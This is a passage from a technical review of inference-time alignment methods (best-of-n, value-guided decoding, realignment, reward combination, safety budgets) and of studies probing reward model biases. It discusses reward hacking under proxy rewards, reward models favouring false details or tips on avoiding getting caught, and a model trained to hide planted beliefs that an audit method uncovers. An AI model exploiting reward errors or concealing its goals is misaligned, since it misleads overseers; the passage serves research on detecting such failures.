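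The method applies this penalty through rejection sampling. Huang and colleagues prove that it can achieve the best possible guarantee under the ordinary definition of coverage, and that drawing more responses doesn't make it worse. On GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the pessimistic method's accuracy did not fall. The pessimistic method's proxy reward leveled off at a value set by the strength of the penalty. A developer still has to choose that strength, and a poor choice could make the method too conservative or too reliant on the proxy reward.

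### Searching near uncertain tokens

Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization (GGRO) makes fewer and more local choices. When the base model's entropy over the next token exceeds a threshold, the program inserts a "nudging" token. It picks this token using the reward model's gradient, which indicates how changing a token would affect the reward. The base model then continues until the next uncertain point. The program can repeat this several times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward.

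*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* claims that its method, GGRO, resists reward hacking better than best-of-n does. The paper's explanation is that GGRO chooses among fewer than ten versions of a segment, so it rarely reaches the extreme scores where the reward model's errors dominate. The paper tests this with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It compares the two methods by running time, using 2 to 48 responses for best-of-n and 1 to 8 refinement steps for GGRO. The accuracy of best-of-n peaked and then declined while its reward kept rising. GGRO's accuracy rose throughout, and its reward levelled off.

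These results show that GGRO can use extra time without losing accuracy, at least up to eight steps. But GGRO ended at a lower reward than best-of-n, as best-of-n with a smaller n would have, so the results don't establish that GGRO exploits the reward model less at the same level of reward. Comparing accuracy at equal proxy reward, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-n and PPO, would show whether GGRO searches better or just optimizes the reward less.

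The practical difference is also small on this test. In the paper's main results, GGRO scored 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, rejection sampling 53.2%, best-of-64 52.5% and the unguided model 44.1%. Without the gradient, GGRO still scored 52.9%, but that version wasn't tested with increasing computation, so it isn't clear whether the gradient or the small number of candidates prevents the decline. The gradient is also a concern because following a network's gradient is a standard way to construct adversarial examples against it.

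### Is decoding safer than fine-tuning?

An operator who discovers over-optimisation during decoding can fix it by reducing n, which takes effect with the next response. In the rare-flaw example, reducing n from 100 to 10 would raise average quality from −0.35 to 1.20. A developer whose fine-tuned model is over-optimised has to go back to an earlier version, if one exists, or train again.

Best-of-n also caps how much more likely any output can become, so rare tricks stay rare. Reinforcement learning has no comparable cap, so an optimiser that finds a trick a few times can reinforce it until the model uses it routinely. But the cap gives little protection against common flaws. If 1% of responses contain a flaw, best-of-100 draws at least one of them 63% of the time. Blockwise and tree searches have much looser caps.

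Fine-tuning uses the reward model only on training prompts, whereas guided decoding uses it on every prompt that users send. Nobody will have checked the reward model on some of those kinds of prompts, and the search will favor outputs that the reward model scores too highly. A fine-tuned model can also behave badly on unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't use the reward model to choose its outputs while answering.

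Guided decoding is also harder to test than fine-tuning. A developer can test a fine-tuned model and then release exactly the model that passed. With guided decoding, the behaviour depends on the base model, the scorer and the search settings together, so testing the base model alone reveals little about the result. A developer can test the whole combination, although best-of-100 requires generating 100 candidates for each test response. However, every later change to the settings produces an untested policy. Increasing the guidance strength is a greater concern than reducing it, because reducing it moves the system back towards the base model.

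There is little direct evidence on whether decoding is safer than training when the reward is wrong. Gao and colleagues' comparison of best-of-n with PPO is the closest to a like-for-like test, because both methods used the same proxies and the same gold model. It doesn't support the idea that decoding is inherently safer, since the two methods behaved similarly at equal proxy scores and PPO reached the higher peak. Aouad and colleagues found nearly the same dependence on data for best-of-n and for the tilted distribution, but they approximated that distribution by reweighting sampled responses, so they didn't test what an actual training run would do.

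The comparison with fine-tuning is missing for the methods most like the Trajectory Transformer's planner. Gao and colleagues left beam search for future work. The experiments by Khalaf and colleagues, by Huang and colleagues, and on GGRO compare decoding methods only with one another. Han and colleagues compared decoding with PPO on concise summaries, and PPO won on reward but lost with GPT-4 as judge. That is a single comparison, with no curve showing where either method peaks.

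The argument for decoding is therefore that it is easier to control, since it has not been shown to resist bad rewards. Best-of-n with a modest n, calibrated against trustworthy judgements, is easier to correct than a fine-tuned model, and there is a known limit on how much more likely it can make rare failures. This advantage depends on someone checking true quality, because the proxy reward will keep rising whether or not quality improves.

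## Can the goal be swapped?

Lowering n is the simplest change an operator can make to a decoder's goal. A developer may also want to replace the reward, reweight it, combine it with other rewards, or keep the reward but change the language model. Mudgal et al. and Han et al. tested several of these changes and argued that ordinary fine-tuning needs a new training run for each change.

A fair comparison should include more flexible forms of fine-tuning, such as adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay frozen. The usual design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large one. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 64 has about 524,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly, so a developer can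 keep one base model and load a different adapter for each goal.

| Where the goal sits | New reward | New strength | New mix of rewards | New base model | Extra cost per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Works at once | Change n | Add the scores | Works at once | n − 1 more responses |
| Value function | Train a new one | Change λ | Add the values | May need retraining | Scoring every candidate |
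| Adapter | Train a new one | Mix with base model's outputs | Average the weights | Train a new one | None, or double when mixing outputs |
| Prompt | Write new text | Reword it | Add instructions | Usually works at once | A longer input |

### Replacing the objective

Best-of-n can use anything that scores a finished response, such as a reward model, a word counter or another language model with a written rubric. A developer can change the scorer between requests, but the base model still has to generate responses that the new scorer rates highly.

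Best-of-n generates n responses for every answer. Value-guided decoding can take much less compute per answer, but a value function predicts one particular reward, so a new reward needs a new value function. In Han and colleagues' summarisation test, Value Augmented Sampling matched best-of-128 with 21 model passes per token instead of 128, which gives a rough idea of when training a value function is worthwhile.

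Suppose the developer generates 96,000 training responses, the largest number in the data-size experiment. Training a value network of the same size as the language model on them, in one pass, takes about three times as much computation again, bringing the total to the equivalent of 384,000 ordinary responses. If the value function saves the equivalent of 107 responses per answer, it makes up for that computation after about 3,600 answers. For a second reward, the developer can rescore the stored responses instead of generating new ones, which lowers the number to about 2,700. These rough estimates leave out failed training runs and the computation used for scoring. A busy service would reach these numbers quickly, while someone who wants an unusual style for ten replies would do better with best-of-n or a prompt.

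Like a value function, an adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged but needs one training run for each reward. When the goal changes, a value function therefore has more in common with an adapter than with best-of-n. Training the adapter may take a lot of compute and be unstable if it uses reinforcement learning, but afterwards the model generates text with the usual amount of compute.

A new goal also needs a new reward. A program can measure length, and Han and colleagues used an existing classifier to measure formality. Learning a new human preference usually requires new comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest it takes thousands. Prompting avoids the need for a reward if the base model can already follow the request.

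### Changing its strength

Under the mean-reward rule, the value function doesn't depend on λ, so an operator can choose a different λ for each user without training anything.

Han and colleagues tested this with a Llama 2 7B model they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained one value function for brevity and another for formality, using prompts about 15,000 topics. With the brevity function, average response length fell steadily as λ rose. For formality, they gave examples instead of measurements. When the model was asked to explain data compression, its answer contained jokes and rhymes at a low setting and was a plain technical definition at a high one. They present the method as a complement to prompting, which can take a lot of trial and error when the user wants an exact degree of some quality. They didn't compare it with prompts that asked for a certain length or tone.

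Exact prefix values are less convenient because they depend on λ. In the three-response example, where A always earns 0.5 and B earns 0 or 1, the logarithms of the exact values for λ = 2 are 1.00 and 1.43. Doubling them doesn't give the correct logarithms for λ = 4, which are 2.00 and 3.33. A decoder that used the doubled logarithms would choose B 70% of the time instead of 79%. Q♯ avoids this problem because the reward distribution it learns gives the exact value for any λ.

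Han and colleagues state that control of this kind isn't possible with PPO. But Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, had already found a way to adjust a trained model's strength. If training has reached the tilted distribution, the ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's is proportional to exp(λ × reward). Raising that ratio to a power m therefore multiplies the guidance strength by m:

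new probability of y ∝ π_ref(y | x) × ( π_trained(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )^m

Nobody can normalise this over all possible responses, so the method applies it one token at a time by mixing the two models' logits:

new logits = m × trained logits + (1 − m) × base logits

Setting m to 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the trained model, and 2 approximates the model that training with twice the guidance strength would produce. The token-by-token version makes the same approximation as doubling the log-values. In the three-response example, a model trained perfectly with λ = 2 would choose B 70% of the time at m = 2, not 79%.

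Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that realigned models behave much like models retrained at the corresponding strength. When they asked Zephyr-7B for help making a fake credit card, it gave instructions at m = 0 and warned against the idea at m = 1, and at m = 10 its warning began to lose coherence. Whoever controls the decoder can also give the model a worse goal.

Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for decoding. Liu and colleagues also tried mixing the models' weights, which avoided this overhead but performed worse.

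*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2025) takes the same idea to its limit. As m grows, the mixture puts more and more weight on the token with the highest ratio of trained to base probability. The paper's decoder simply picks the token with the highest ratio among those to which the DPO model gives at least a tenth of the probability of its most likely token.

| Token | DPO model | Model before DPO | Ratio | Outcome |
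|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | Loses to B |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | Chosen |
| C | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | Too improbable to consider |

Without the filter, the method would choose C, and Berdoz and colleagues found that unrestricted maximisation produces degenerate text.

The filtered method, Alignment-Aware Decoding, received an average score of 19.27 from an external reward model for Llama 8B and the Skywork preference data, compared with 14.15 for best-of-2 and 13.64 for ordinary greedy decoding from the DPO model. Best-of-4 reached a similar score on the Skywork data but took about twice as much computation. On AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as judge, the method beat greedy decoding from the same DPO model in 77% of comparisons. It won only 44% with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a different dataset.

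This approach makes further use of a goal that DPO has already trained into the model. It needs both versions of the language model but no separate reward model or value function. Replacing the goal takes another DPO run.

### Combining objectives

Mudgal and colleagues found that responses became longer when the decoder chose blocks by the helpfulness and harmlessness value alone. They then subtracted a multiple of the length value from each block's score, which kept responses near their original length but lowered the win rate. Some of the original gain apparently depended on longer answers, though the experiment doesn't show whether the extra text was useful or the judge favoured length.

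The two value functions could share a decoder because mean-reward values add up:

V for (a × reward 1 + b × reward 2) = a × V₁ + b × V₂

The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so this holds even when the rewards conflict. The weights should still account for the reward models' different scales. With equal weights, a reward that varies by ten points would dominate one that varies by one.

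The exact prefix values for two separate rewards don't generally sum to the exact prefix value for their total. Suppose λ = 4 and the base model is equally likely to choose token A or token B. A gives 0.5 on both rewards. B gives 1 on one reward and 0 on the other, and either reward is equally likely to be the one that gets 1. The total is always 1, so the exact rule for the total leaves the two tokens equally likely.

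| First token | Possible reward pairs | Log of exact value for the total | Sum of separate log-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| B | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 4.00 | 6.65 |

Adding the separately computed log-values makes the decoder pick B with probability 0.93. Each value function assumes that later decoding will steer towards the ending where its own reward is 1, but the two endings are opposites and no response can have both.

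The sum of the log-values would be exact if the two rewards were independent after each prefix, but too low if they rose and fell together. For example, if B led to either (1, 1) or (0, 0), the correct log-value would be 7.31, but the sum would still be 6.65. The error matters most where goals conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness do when a user asks for something dangerous.

A developer can avoid the error by training an exact value function for each mixture, but this loses much of the convenience of separate scorers. Learning the joint distribution of the rewards would also work, but that distribution is harder to predict. The mean-reward rule is easy to recombine because it leaves out the later steering that makes exact values interact. Best-of-n avoids the problem by adding the actual scores of finished responses.

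Fine-tuned models can be combined as well. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one copy of a model for each reward, starting from the same weights, and then average the copies' weights:

combined weights = a × weights for reward 1 + (1 − a) × weights for reward 2

Averaging the weights of the two copies works here because they share a starting point and fine-tuning doesn't take them far from it. It fails for networks trained from scratch. The operator can change *a* at any time, and the combined model takes no more compute to run than a single model.

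Rame and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-7B with LoRA adapters and two reward models per task. For comparison, they trained a separate model for each of several mixtures of the rewards. They measured how far each approach fell short of an ideal point on both rewards. The shortfall on news summaries was 0.367 for the averaged weights and 0.340 for the separately trained models, and on Reddit summaries it was 1.176 and 1.186. Averaging the weights from two training runs therefore came close to training a new model for every mixture. Mudgal and colleagues wrote that their experiment would be impossible with training-time methods, though they acknowledge in their discussion of related work that rewarded soups offer an approximate way around that.

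Han and colleagues compared the two approaches on summaries, giving equal weight to support from the source, coverage of the main ideas and conciseness. Value Augmented Sampling outperformed both a rewarded soup and a model trained with PPO on the sum of the rewards. The PPO model found a reasonable balance partway through training, then collapsed towards one of the rewards. This is good evidence that separately trained value functions can work together. It is weaker evidence against soups in general, because the soup also combined models trained with PPO, which Han and colleagues had trouble training in other tests. They also tested only this equal weighting of the rewards.

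Value guidance takes more compute with each added objective. With 20 candidates per token and three value networks as large as the language model, every token takes 61 model passes, compared with 21 for one value network. A single network that predicts all three values would avoid most of the extra compute, but the developer would have to know the objectives in advance. A soup needs one pass per token regardless of how many rewards it combines.

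### Setting the trade-off with a limit

Changing the weights is easy, but choosing them is not. A developer who cares about safety may find it more natural to set a limit on harm than to decide how many points of helpfulness a point of harm is worth. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, turn such a limit into a weight. They train a cost model that scores harmfulness alongside the usual reward model, then look for the policy that maximises

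λ × (average reward) − KL(π ‖ π_ref), with average cost no higher than the budget

The solution is a tilted distribution with a modified reward:

combined reward = reward − p × cost

The number p is the price of harm. Chittepu and colleagues find it as follows:

1. The base model writes 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and the two scorers rate them.
2. For a trial value of p, the program weights the responses to each prompt by exp(λ × combined reward) and calculates the average cost.
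3. If the average is above the budget, the program raises p. If it is below, the program lowers p, but never below zero.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds the lowest price that meets the budget, then gives the combined reward to best-of-n or another decoder.

The search is reliable because raising p never raises the average harm. The average falls at a rate of λ times the variance of the harm, so raising p has little effect once the likely responses are about equally harmful. Changing the limit on average harm only requires redoing the arithmetic, without new responses or training.

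Chittepu and colleagues tried a range of budgets with Llama 3.2 3B and best-of-20:

| Budget for average cost | Price of harm | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | — |

Tightening the budget from −4.25 to −4.50 makes the required penalty weight ten times as large, so the developer can see that the base model has few safer responses left. A developer who set the weight by hand would not get this warning. At −5.00, no weight is large enough to meet the budget, because the decoder can only choose among responses the base model writes.

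Chittepu and colleagues describe the calibration as exact for methods that choose among whole responses, including best-of-n. It is exact only for the tilted distribution, which best-of-n approximates. With a budget of −3.50, the calibration set a small penalty weight even though best-of-20 already met the budget without one, so in this case the error was on the safe side. For token-level methods, they call the penalty weight a heuristic because those methods don't sample from the tilted distribution over full responses.

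The limit is also harder to interpret than it sounds. The cost model learns from comparisons, so its zero point is arbitrary, and a limit of −4 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of harmful replies. Chittepu and colleagues set the limit at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen because the Llama model already had a low average cost. A cost model that predicted the probability of harm would make the limit much easier to interpret. An average can also hide rare but severe failures, and Chittepu and colleagues note this weakness in earlier work on expected cost.

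When dedicated reward and cost models scored the Llama responses, best-of-n with the calibrated penalty had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the decoding methods. Safe RLHF, which trains the language model under the same kind of limit, had a better balance than any of them. All the token-level methods were less helpful than the unguided model.

GPT-4o-mini produced a broadly similar ranking, but its ratings of best-of-n hardly changed whether the penalty weight was zero, the calibrated 0.6 or an excessive 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues think this judge conflates helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated models. That explanation is plausible, but changing the weight may also have affected the learned scores more than anything a reader would notice. Human ratings could help settle the question.

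### Moving to another base model

A reward model scores finished text, so in principle it can score any language model's responses. Its accuracy may drop if a new model's responses are unlike the text the reward model was trained on. A value function is more closely tied to one base model, because it predicts how that model will finish a response.

Suppose a maths problem has two possible openings. One begins a proof, which a small model completes correctly 20% of the time and a large model 90% of the time. The other leads to a partial answer that earns either model a reward of 0.4 out of 1. A value function trained on the small model's responses rightly steers the small model to the partial answer. If the same value function guided the large model, it would steer that model away from a proof it could probably finish.

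Mudgal and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They trained value functions for PaLM 2-XXS and used them, without retraining, to guide PaLM 2-S towards longer replies and PaLM 2-XS towards more helpful and harmless ones. In both cases the guided model performed about as well as best-of-n, the strongest baseline. This suggests that developers who often update their base model may not need to retrain the value function each time.

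The experiment didn't include value functions trained for the new models, so it didn't measure how much performance was lost in the transfer. All the models also belonged to the PaLM 2 family. A model from another developer might split text into different tokens, which would especially complicate token-level guidance. It might also finish the same prefix quite differently.

Mudgal and colleagues also applied a value function to a version of the original model already trained with DPO for helpfulness and harmlessness. The value function's training hadn't included that version. With eight candidates per block, the combination matched what guidance alone achieved with 32. About half of the combination's total KL divergence came from DPO and half from guidance. A developer can therefore train part of a goal into the model and leave the rest to the decoder. DPO and guidance were both aimed at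 the same goal here, so the result doesn't show that a decoder can easily reverse a goal already in the weights.

Han and colleagues trained their value function for GPT-3.5 on that model's own responses, so the experiment tested whether the method works through OpenAI's interface more than whether a value function transfers to a different model. The method relied on token probabilities returned by the interface, and a provider can withdraw those or update the model. They also tested a value function on new kinds of prompt. After training on one set of dialogues, it raised Llama 2 7B's score on MT-Bench, a broader conversation test, from 3.38 to 4.29, compared with 3.91 for DPO.

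Scorers such as ARGS and PARGS learn from preference data instead of a base model's responses, so changing the base model doesn't make their training targets out of date. However, they may guide decoding less well. In Chittepu and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini as judge, Controlled Decoding's CD-Q was the strongest token-level method, and ARGS and PARGS did poorly on helpfulness. The researchers attribute this to CD-Q being trained to predict future reward.

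An adapter is the hardest to move because its matrices fit one model's layers, but the behaviour it teaches can still be transferred to another model. Berdoz and colleagues describe emulated fine-tuning, which compares a tuned model with its untuned version and uses the difference in their log-probabilities to steer a third model. Ding and colleagues' tree search used two small models to steer a larger one in this way. This method requires running the extra models during decoding.

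### Trying a goal before training it in

Developers can apply a goal during decoding first and train it into the model later. Liu and colleagues suggest using decoding-time realignment to try many alignment strengths, then retraining only at the most promising ones. This avoids most of the training runs and the need to run two models for every user.

Berdoz and colleagues used a decoder to generate training data. They began with a Llama 3B model and a tenth of a preference dataset. They generated preferred responses with Alignment-Aware Decoding and rejected ones by ordinary sampling from the DPO model, then ran another round of DPO on the pairs. After further training of this kind, the model nearly matched one trained on the full dataset, even with ordinary decoding. Because the stronger goal was now in the weights, using it required no extra computation during decoding, but replacing it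 would take more training.

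## Can the goal be inspected?

Inspecting a goal may mean locating the component that holds it, understanding what it rewards, or tracing its effect on a particular response. A system can allow any one of these without the others, and a user can swap a goal without understanding it.

### Locating the objective

In reward-guided decoding, the added objective is easy to locate because the scorer is a separate model or program. Anyone with a copy can run it on any text without generating a response.

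Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to weights throughout the model, and no particular group of them encodes the goal. An adapter is easier to isolate because its weights sit in a separate file, but it works by altering the base model's internal calculations and doesn't output a score for comparing two responses. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, count this as a drawback of the method because people can inspect an explicit reward model.

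Only the goal the developer added is easy to locate in this way. The base model's existing tendencies, including any hidden goals, remain in its weights.

### What reward models reward

People can know where the scorer is without knowing what it rewards. To investigate what reward models favor, Christian and colleagues scored every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested ten leading open reward models built on either Gemma or Llama, which have vocabularies of about 256,000 and 128,000 tokens respectively. Because the search covers the whole vocabulary, it always finds the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

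Two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens very differently. The Gemma-based model ranked "LOVE" first and gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first, and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suspect such words appear unusually often in the rejected responses of the training data.

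Another comparison used a website where 12,515 people had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.29 between the reward models and the human ranking, and 0.55 between reward models. "Universe" ranked first for people and 320th on average for the reward models. "Black people" ranked about 203rd of more than 7,000 items for people and 6,591st on average for the reward models.

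The site's users are not a representative sample, and a phrase on its own gives a reward model little context. Still, all ten models did well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, so a good benchmark score doesn't rule out gaps as large as these.

Some of the differences come from the language model that developers build the scorer on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten reward models on 54 versions of the question. They sorted the answers with a psychology dictionary that distinguishes "agency" words such as "success" from "communion" words such as "family". For the Gemma-based models, the ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

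Those reward models also differed in their training, so the researchers trained new ones from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Offsetting it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. When they added reward models built on Qwen, even 100,000 comparisons didn't close the gap with the other two families. A developer who chooses a reward model therefore also gets some values from the language model it was built on, and reading the preference data won't reveal them.

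One-word answers are unlike most of the text a decoder has to score. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, worked with full responses instead. They searched for flaws in Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, as follows:

1. A language model reads sampled responses with their rewards and suggests features that the high-scoring ones share.
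2. Another language model rewrites responses to add or remove one feature while changing as little else as possible.
3. The program compares the rewards within each pair, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better response.
4. The program keeps the features that most raise the reward and that the judge most dislikes, generates variations on them and tests again.

The search needs only the scorer's inputs and outputs. It produced 17 candidate biases, and 10 held up on new prompts. One was a bias toward answers about politics with three spaces between words. Another was toward answers that told users who wanted help with unethical behaviour which mistakes get people caught.

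In a separate test, adding plausible but false details to answers about made-up events raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred those versions only 16% of the time. Under the tilted distribution with λ = 1, a reward difference of 2.52 multiplies the base model's odds of producing the false version rather than the other by about 12.

Biases can also depend on the topic. Formatting an answer as a list changed the reward by only 0.02 across a broad mix of prompts but raised it by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides, so an audit on general prompts would miss the effect. What counts as a bias also depends on the judge. One of the ten confirmed "biases" was suggesting a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory was causing the user distress, which many people would consider good advice.

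Known flaws can persist in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user). They also found new biases related to answer order and to the styles of particular language models. Simple adjustments to a reward model's internal activity reduced some biases, but others persisted.

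Explaining a reward model's scores can help correct its biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that generates possible reasons for the scores and discards those that fail a counterfactual test. From 50 pairs of responses, the method identified six suspected biases, including one towards prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on data built from these explanations improved three reward models on two tests of bias, which suggests at least some of the explanations were right.

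### Inside a reward model

These tests show which texts score highly but not how the network calculates the score. In one respect, a reward model is easier to analyse than a language model, because its output is a single number, calculated as a weighted sum of the activity in its last layer. Researchers can therefore divide the score exactly among the network's components.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) measured how much each component of two reward models contributed to the score, then checked whether the components with the largest contributions were also the ones that affected the score most when altered. The check runs the reward model on the better of two responses, replaces one component's activity with its activity on the worse response, and measures how much the score changes.

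For one pair about helpfulness, a component in the last layer contributed 5.60 points, more than any other, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing a component in the first layer moved the score by 30.31 points. Across three pairs per reward model, the rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of replacing it averaged −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other.

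Six tests are very few. Swapping activity in the first layer is also close to swapping the text itself, so a large effect there isn't surprising. The results are still a warning that an exact breakdown of a score may not explain what caused it.

Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a small number of active features, each ideally matching one recognisable concept. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into a reward model, called SARM, so that people can trace each score to a few features. *SAFER* (2025) applies the technique to an existing reward model to find safety-related features, then tests those features by using them to corrupt or clean up preference data. In both cases, somebody still has to check that a feature's label describes what the feature responds to.

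### Which scorers people can read

Some scorers don't need this kind of investigation. The table orders scorers from easiest to hardest to read, based on how they work and not on an experiment.

| Scorer | What a person can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Length formula or unit test | The complete rule | Which unwanted responses also satisfy it |
| Written rubric applied by a model | The instructions, and any reasons the judge writes | How the judge interprets the instructions |
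| Multi-attribute reward model | A score for each named attribute | What raises each score |
| Single learned reward | One number | Which qualities the number reflects |
| Value function distilled from a learned reward | One number | The same, plus the forecast of how the response will continue |

A formula such as log(length / 1,024) needs no interpretation. A unit test, which runs a program and checks the result, is nearly as clear, although code that handles only the tested case would also pass. But people can write exact rules for only a few of the things they want. A rubric can cover vaguer goals such as politeness, but a judge model has to interpret it. The reasons the model writes down may not be the ones that determined its score.

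ArmoRM, one of the two reward models in Nadaf's study, scores 19 objectives and weights them differently for different prompts. Separate scores help a person see which objective decided a comparison, but they don't guarantee that the network's internals are easy to interpret. Nadaf looked for internal directions that represent concepts such as agreement and verbosity, and measured how closely they aligned with the direction that raises the reward. The highest alignment, where 1 is perfect, was 0.08 for ArmoRM and 0.34 for the other model, which gives a single score. The analysis used an average of ArmoRM's 19 directions, which may have hidden a clearer pattern in the individual directions.

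Guidance that takes less compute usually relies on a scorer that is harder to inspect. A rubric judge has to process the instructions along with the response, and may write out its reasoning, while a learned reward model reads the response once and outputs a number. A value function can save more compute by letting the decoder drop weak prefixes before the base model finishes them. But its output combines the reward with a forecast of what the base model will write, so a value of 0.4 could mean a certain but mediocre ending or a 40% chance of an excellent one.

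Suppose the reward is log(length / 1,024), and the value function rates a prefix at −0.7. A person can translate this into a forecast of about 500 tokens and test it by sampling several completions from the base model. The goal is readable from the formula, though the reason for the forecast isn't. If the reward comes from a learned model instead, a low value could mean that the reward model gives low scores to this kind of answer, that the base model tends to finish it badly, or that the value function is wrong.

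Fine-tuning goes one step further in the same direction, because it leaves no scorer to read.

### What a decoder can log

Even when nobody understands a scorer, the decoder can record the scorer's influence on its choices. At each step, it could save the prefix, the candidates, their base probabilities and scores, the value of λ, and the token it chose.

Suppose a user asks whether they can take the battery out of a beeping smoke alarm. The decoder considers four possible first words and applies the mean-reward rule with λ = 3:

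| Candidate | Base probability | Value | Guided probability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.31 | × 0.62 |
| Sure | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.12 | × 0.46 |
| Only | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.42 | × 2.80 |
| No | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.15 | × 1.53 |

The guided probability of "Only" is 0.15 × exp(3 × 0.8) / 3.94 = 0.42, where 3.94 is the total for all four words. If the decoder then draws "Only", the log shows that the base model's most probable word was "Yes" and that guidance made "Only" 2.8 times as likely. The KL divergence for this step is 0.26.

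The log can't show which word the base model would have sampled in a given run, because sampling is random. An investigator can restart the base model from the same prefix several times and compare the answers. Best-of-n makes this comparison easier because every candidate is an ordinary sample from the base model. Its log consists of n finished responses and their n scores, so people can read the rejected responses. Token reweighting with ten candidates per token produces 3,200 scores for a 320-token response, and few of them mean much on their own.

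*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends logging complete trajectories, each component of the reward and flags for suspicious behaviour during reinforcement learning, because exploiting the reward also raises the total score. The same reasoning applies to guided decoding. If the smoke-alarm decoder had combined a helpfulness value with a safety value, logging them separately would show which one raised the score for "Only".

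The log doesn't show why "Only" has a value of 0.8 or why the base model gave "Yes" the highest probability. The value function may have learned that opening with "Only" leads to sound advice about replacing the battery, or merely that cautious openings tend to score well.

The effects of early steps can be hard to see later in the log. For example, after "Only", the base model might continue with "to replace it" almost every time. The entries for those words would show hardly any steering, even though the first step led to them.

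Studying the scorer's internals for every entry would be impractical. Nadaf's replacement test took about 30 minutes per pair of responses on one graphics processor. At that rate, 3,200 tests would take more than two months.

### Reading a goal from a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuned models are more open to inspection than the lack of a separate scorer suggests. The ratio of tuned to base probability, which decoding-time realignment uses to adjust a goal's strength, also gives an implicit reward for any response:

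implicit reward = (1/λ) × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a constant for the prompt

Suppose a response has a log-probability of −40 under the tuned model and −46 under the base model. With λ = 3, its implicit reward is 6/3 = 2, plus the constant. If another response to the same prompt were equally probable under both models, its reward would be two points lower. The calculation takes one pass of each model over the text, even if neither model generated it.

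The comparison also works token by token. If fine-tuning had produced the guided probabilities in the smoke-alarm example, dividing them by the base probabilities would reproduce the last column of the table. Both approaches therefore allow a record of how much the goal changed each choice. The decoder's log also contains the score that caused the change, whereas the ratio between two models shows only the overall result of training, including any unintended side effects.

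The formula also gives an implicit reward for any two models, even if neither came from the other. In their later study, Christian and colleagues used it to compare Llama with Gemma. They had to adjust it because unlikely tokens can have enormous ratios. A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million has a log-ratio of 9.2, while one that rises from 0.01 to 0.40 has a log-ratio of only 3.7. They therefore weighted each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

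weighted score = ½ × (p + q) × log(q / p)

Here p and q are the token's probabilities under the first and second model. The weighted scores are about 0.00000005 for the unlikely token and 0.76 for the other. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Gemma and Llama models, with Gemma as the starting point, so the difference between the two families was visible without a reward model.

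As a check, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer such questions with ten words related to authority, such as "obedience". The weighted score ranked all ten highest. This was an easy test, since the fine-tuning had taught the model to give one-word answers from a short list.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) tries a harder case. It runs a tuned model and its base on ordinary web text, finds the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and lists the most frequent ones. By default, it uses 1,000 passages and 30 positions in each.

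They applied it to a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models favour, for example that recipes should contain chocolate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. The tokens the method listed included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, and related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

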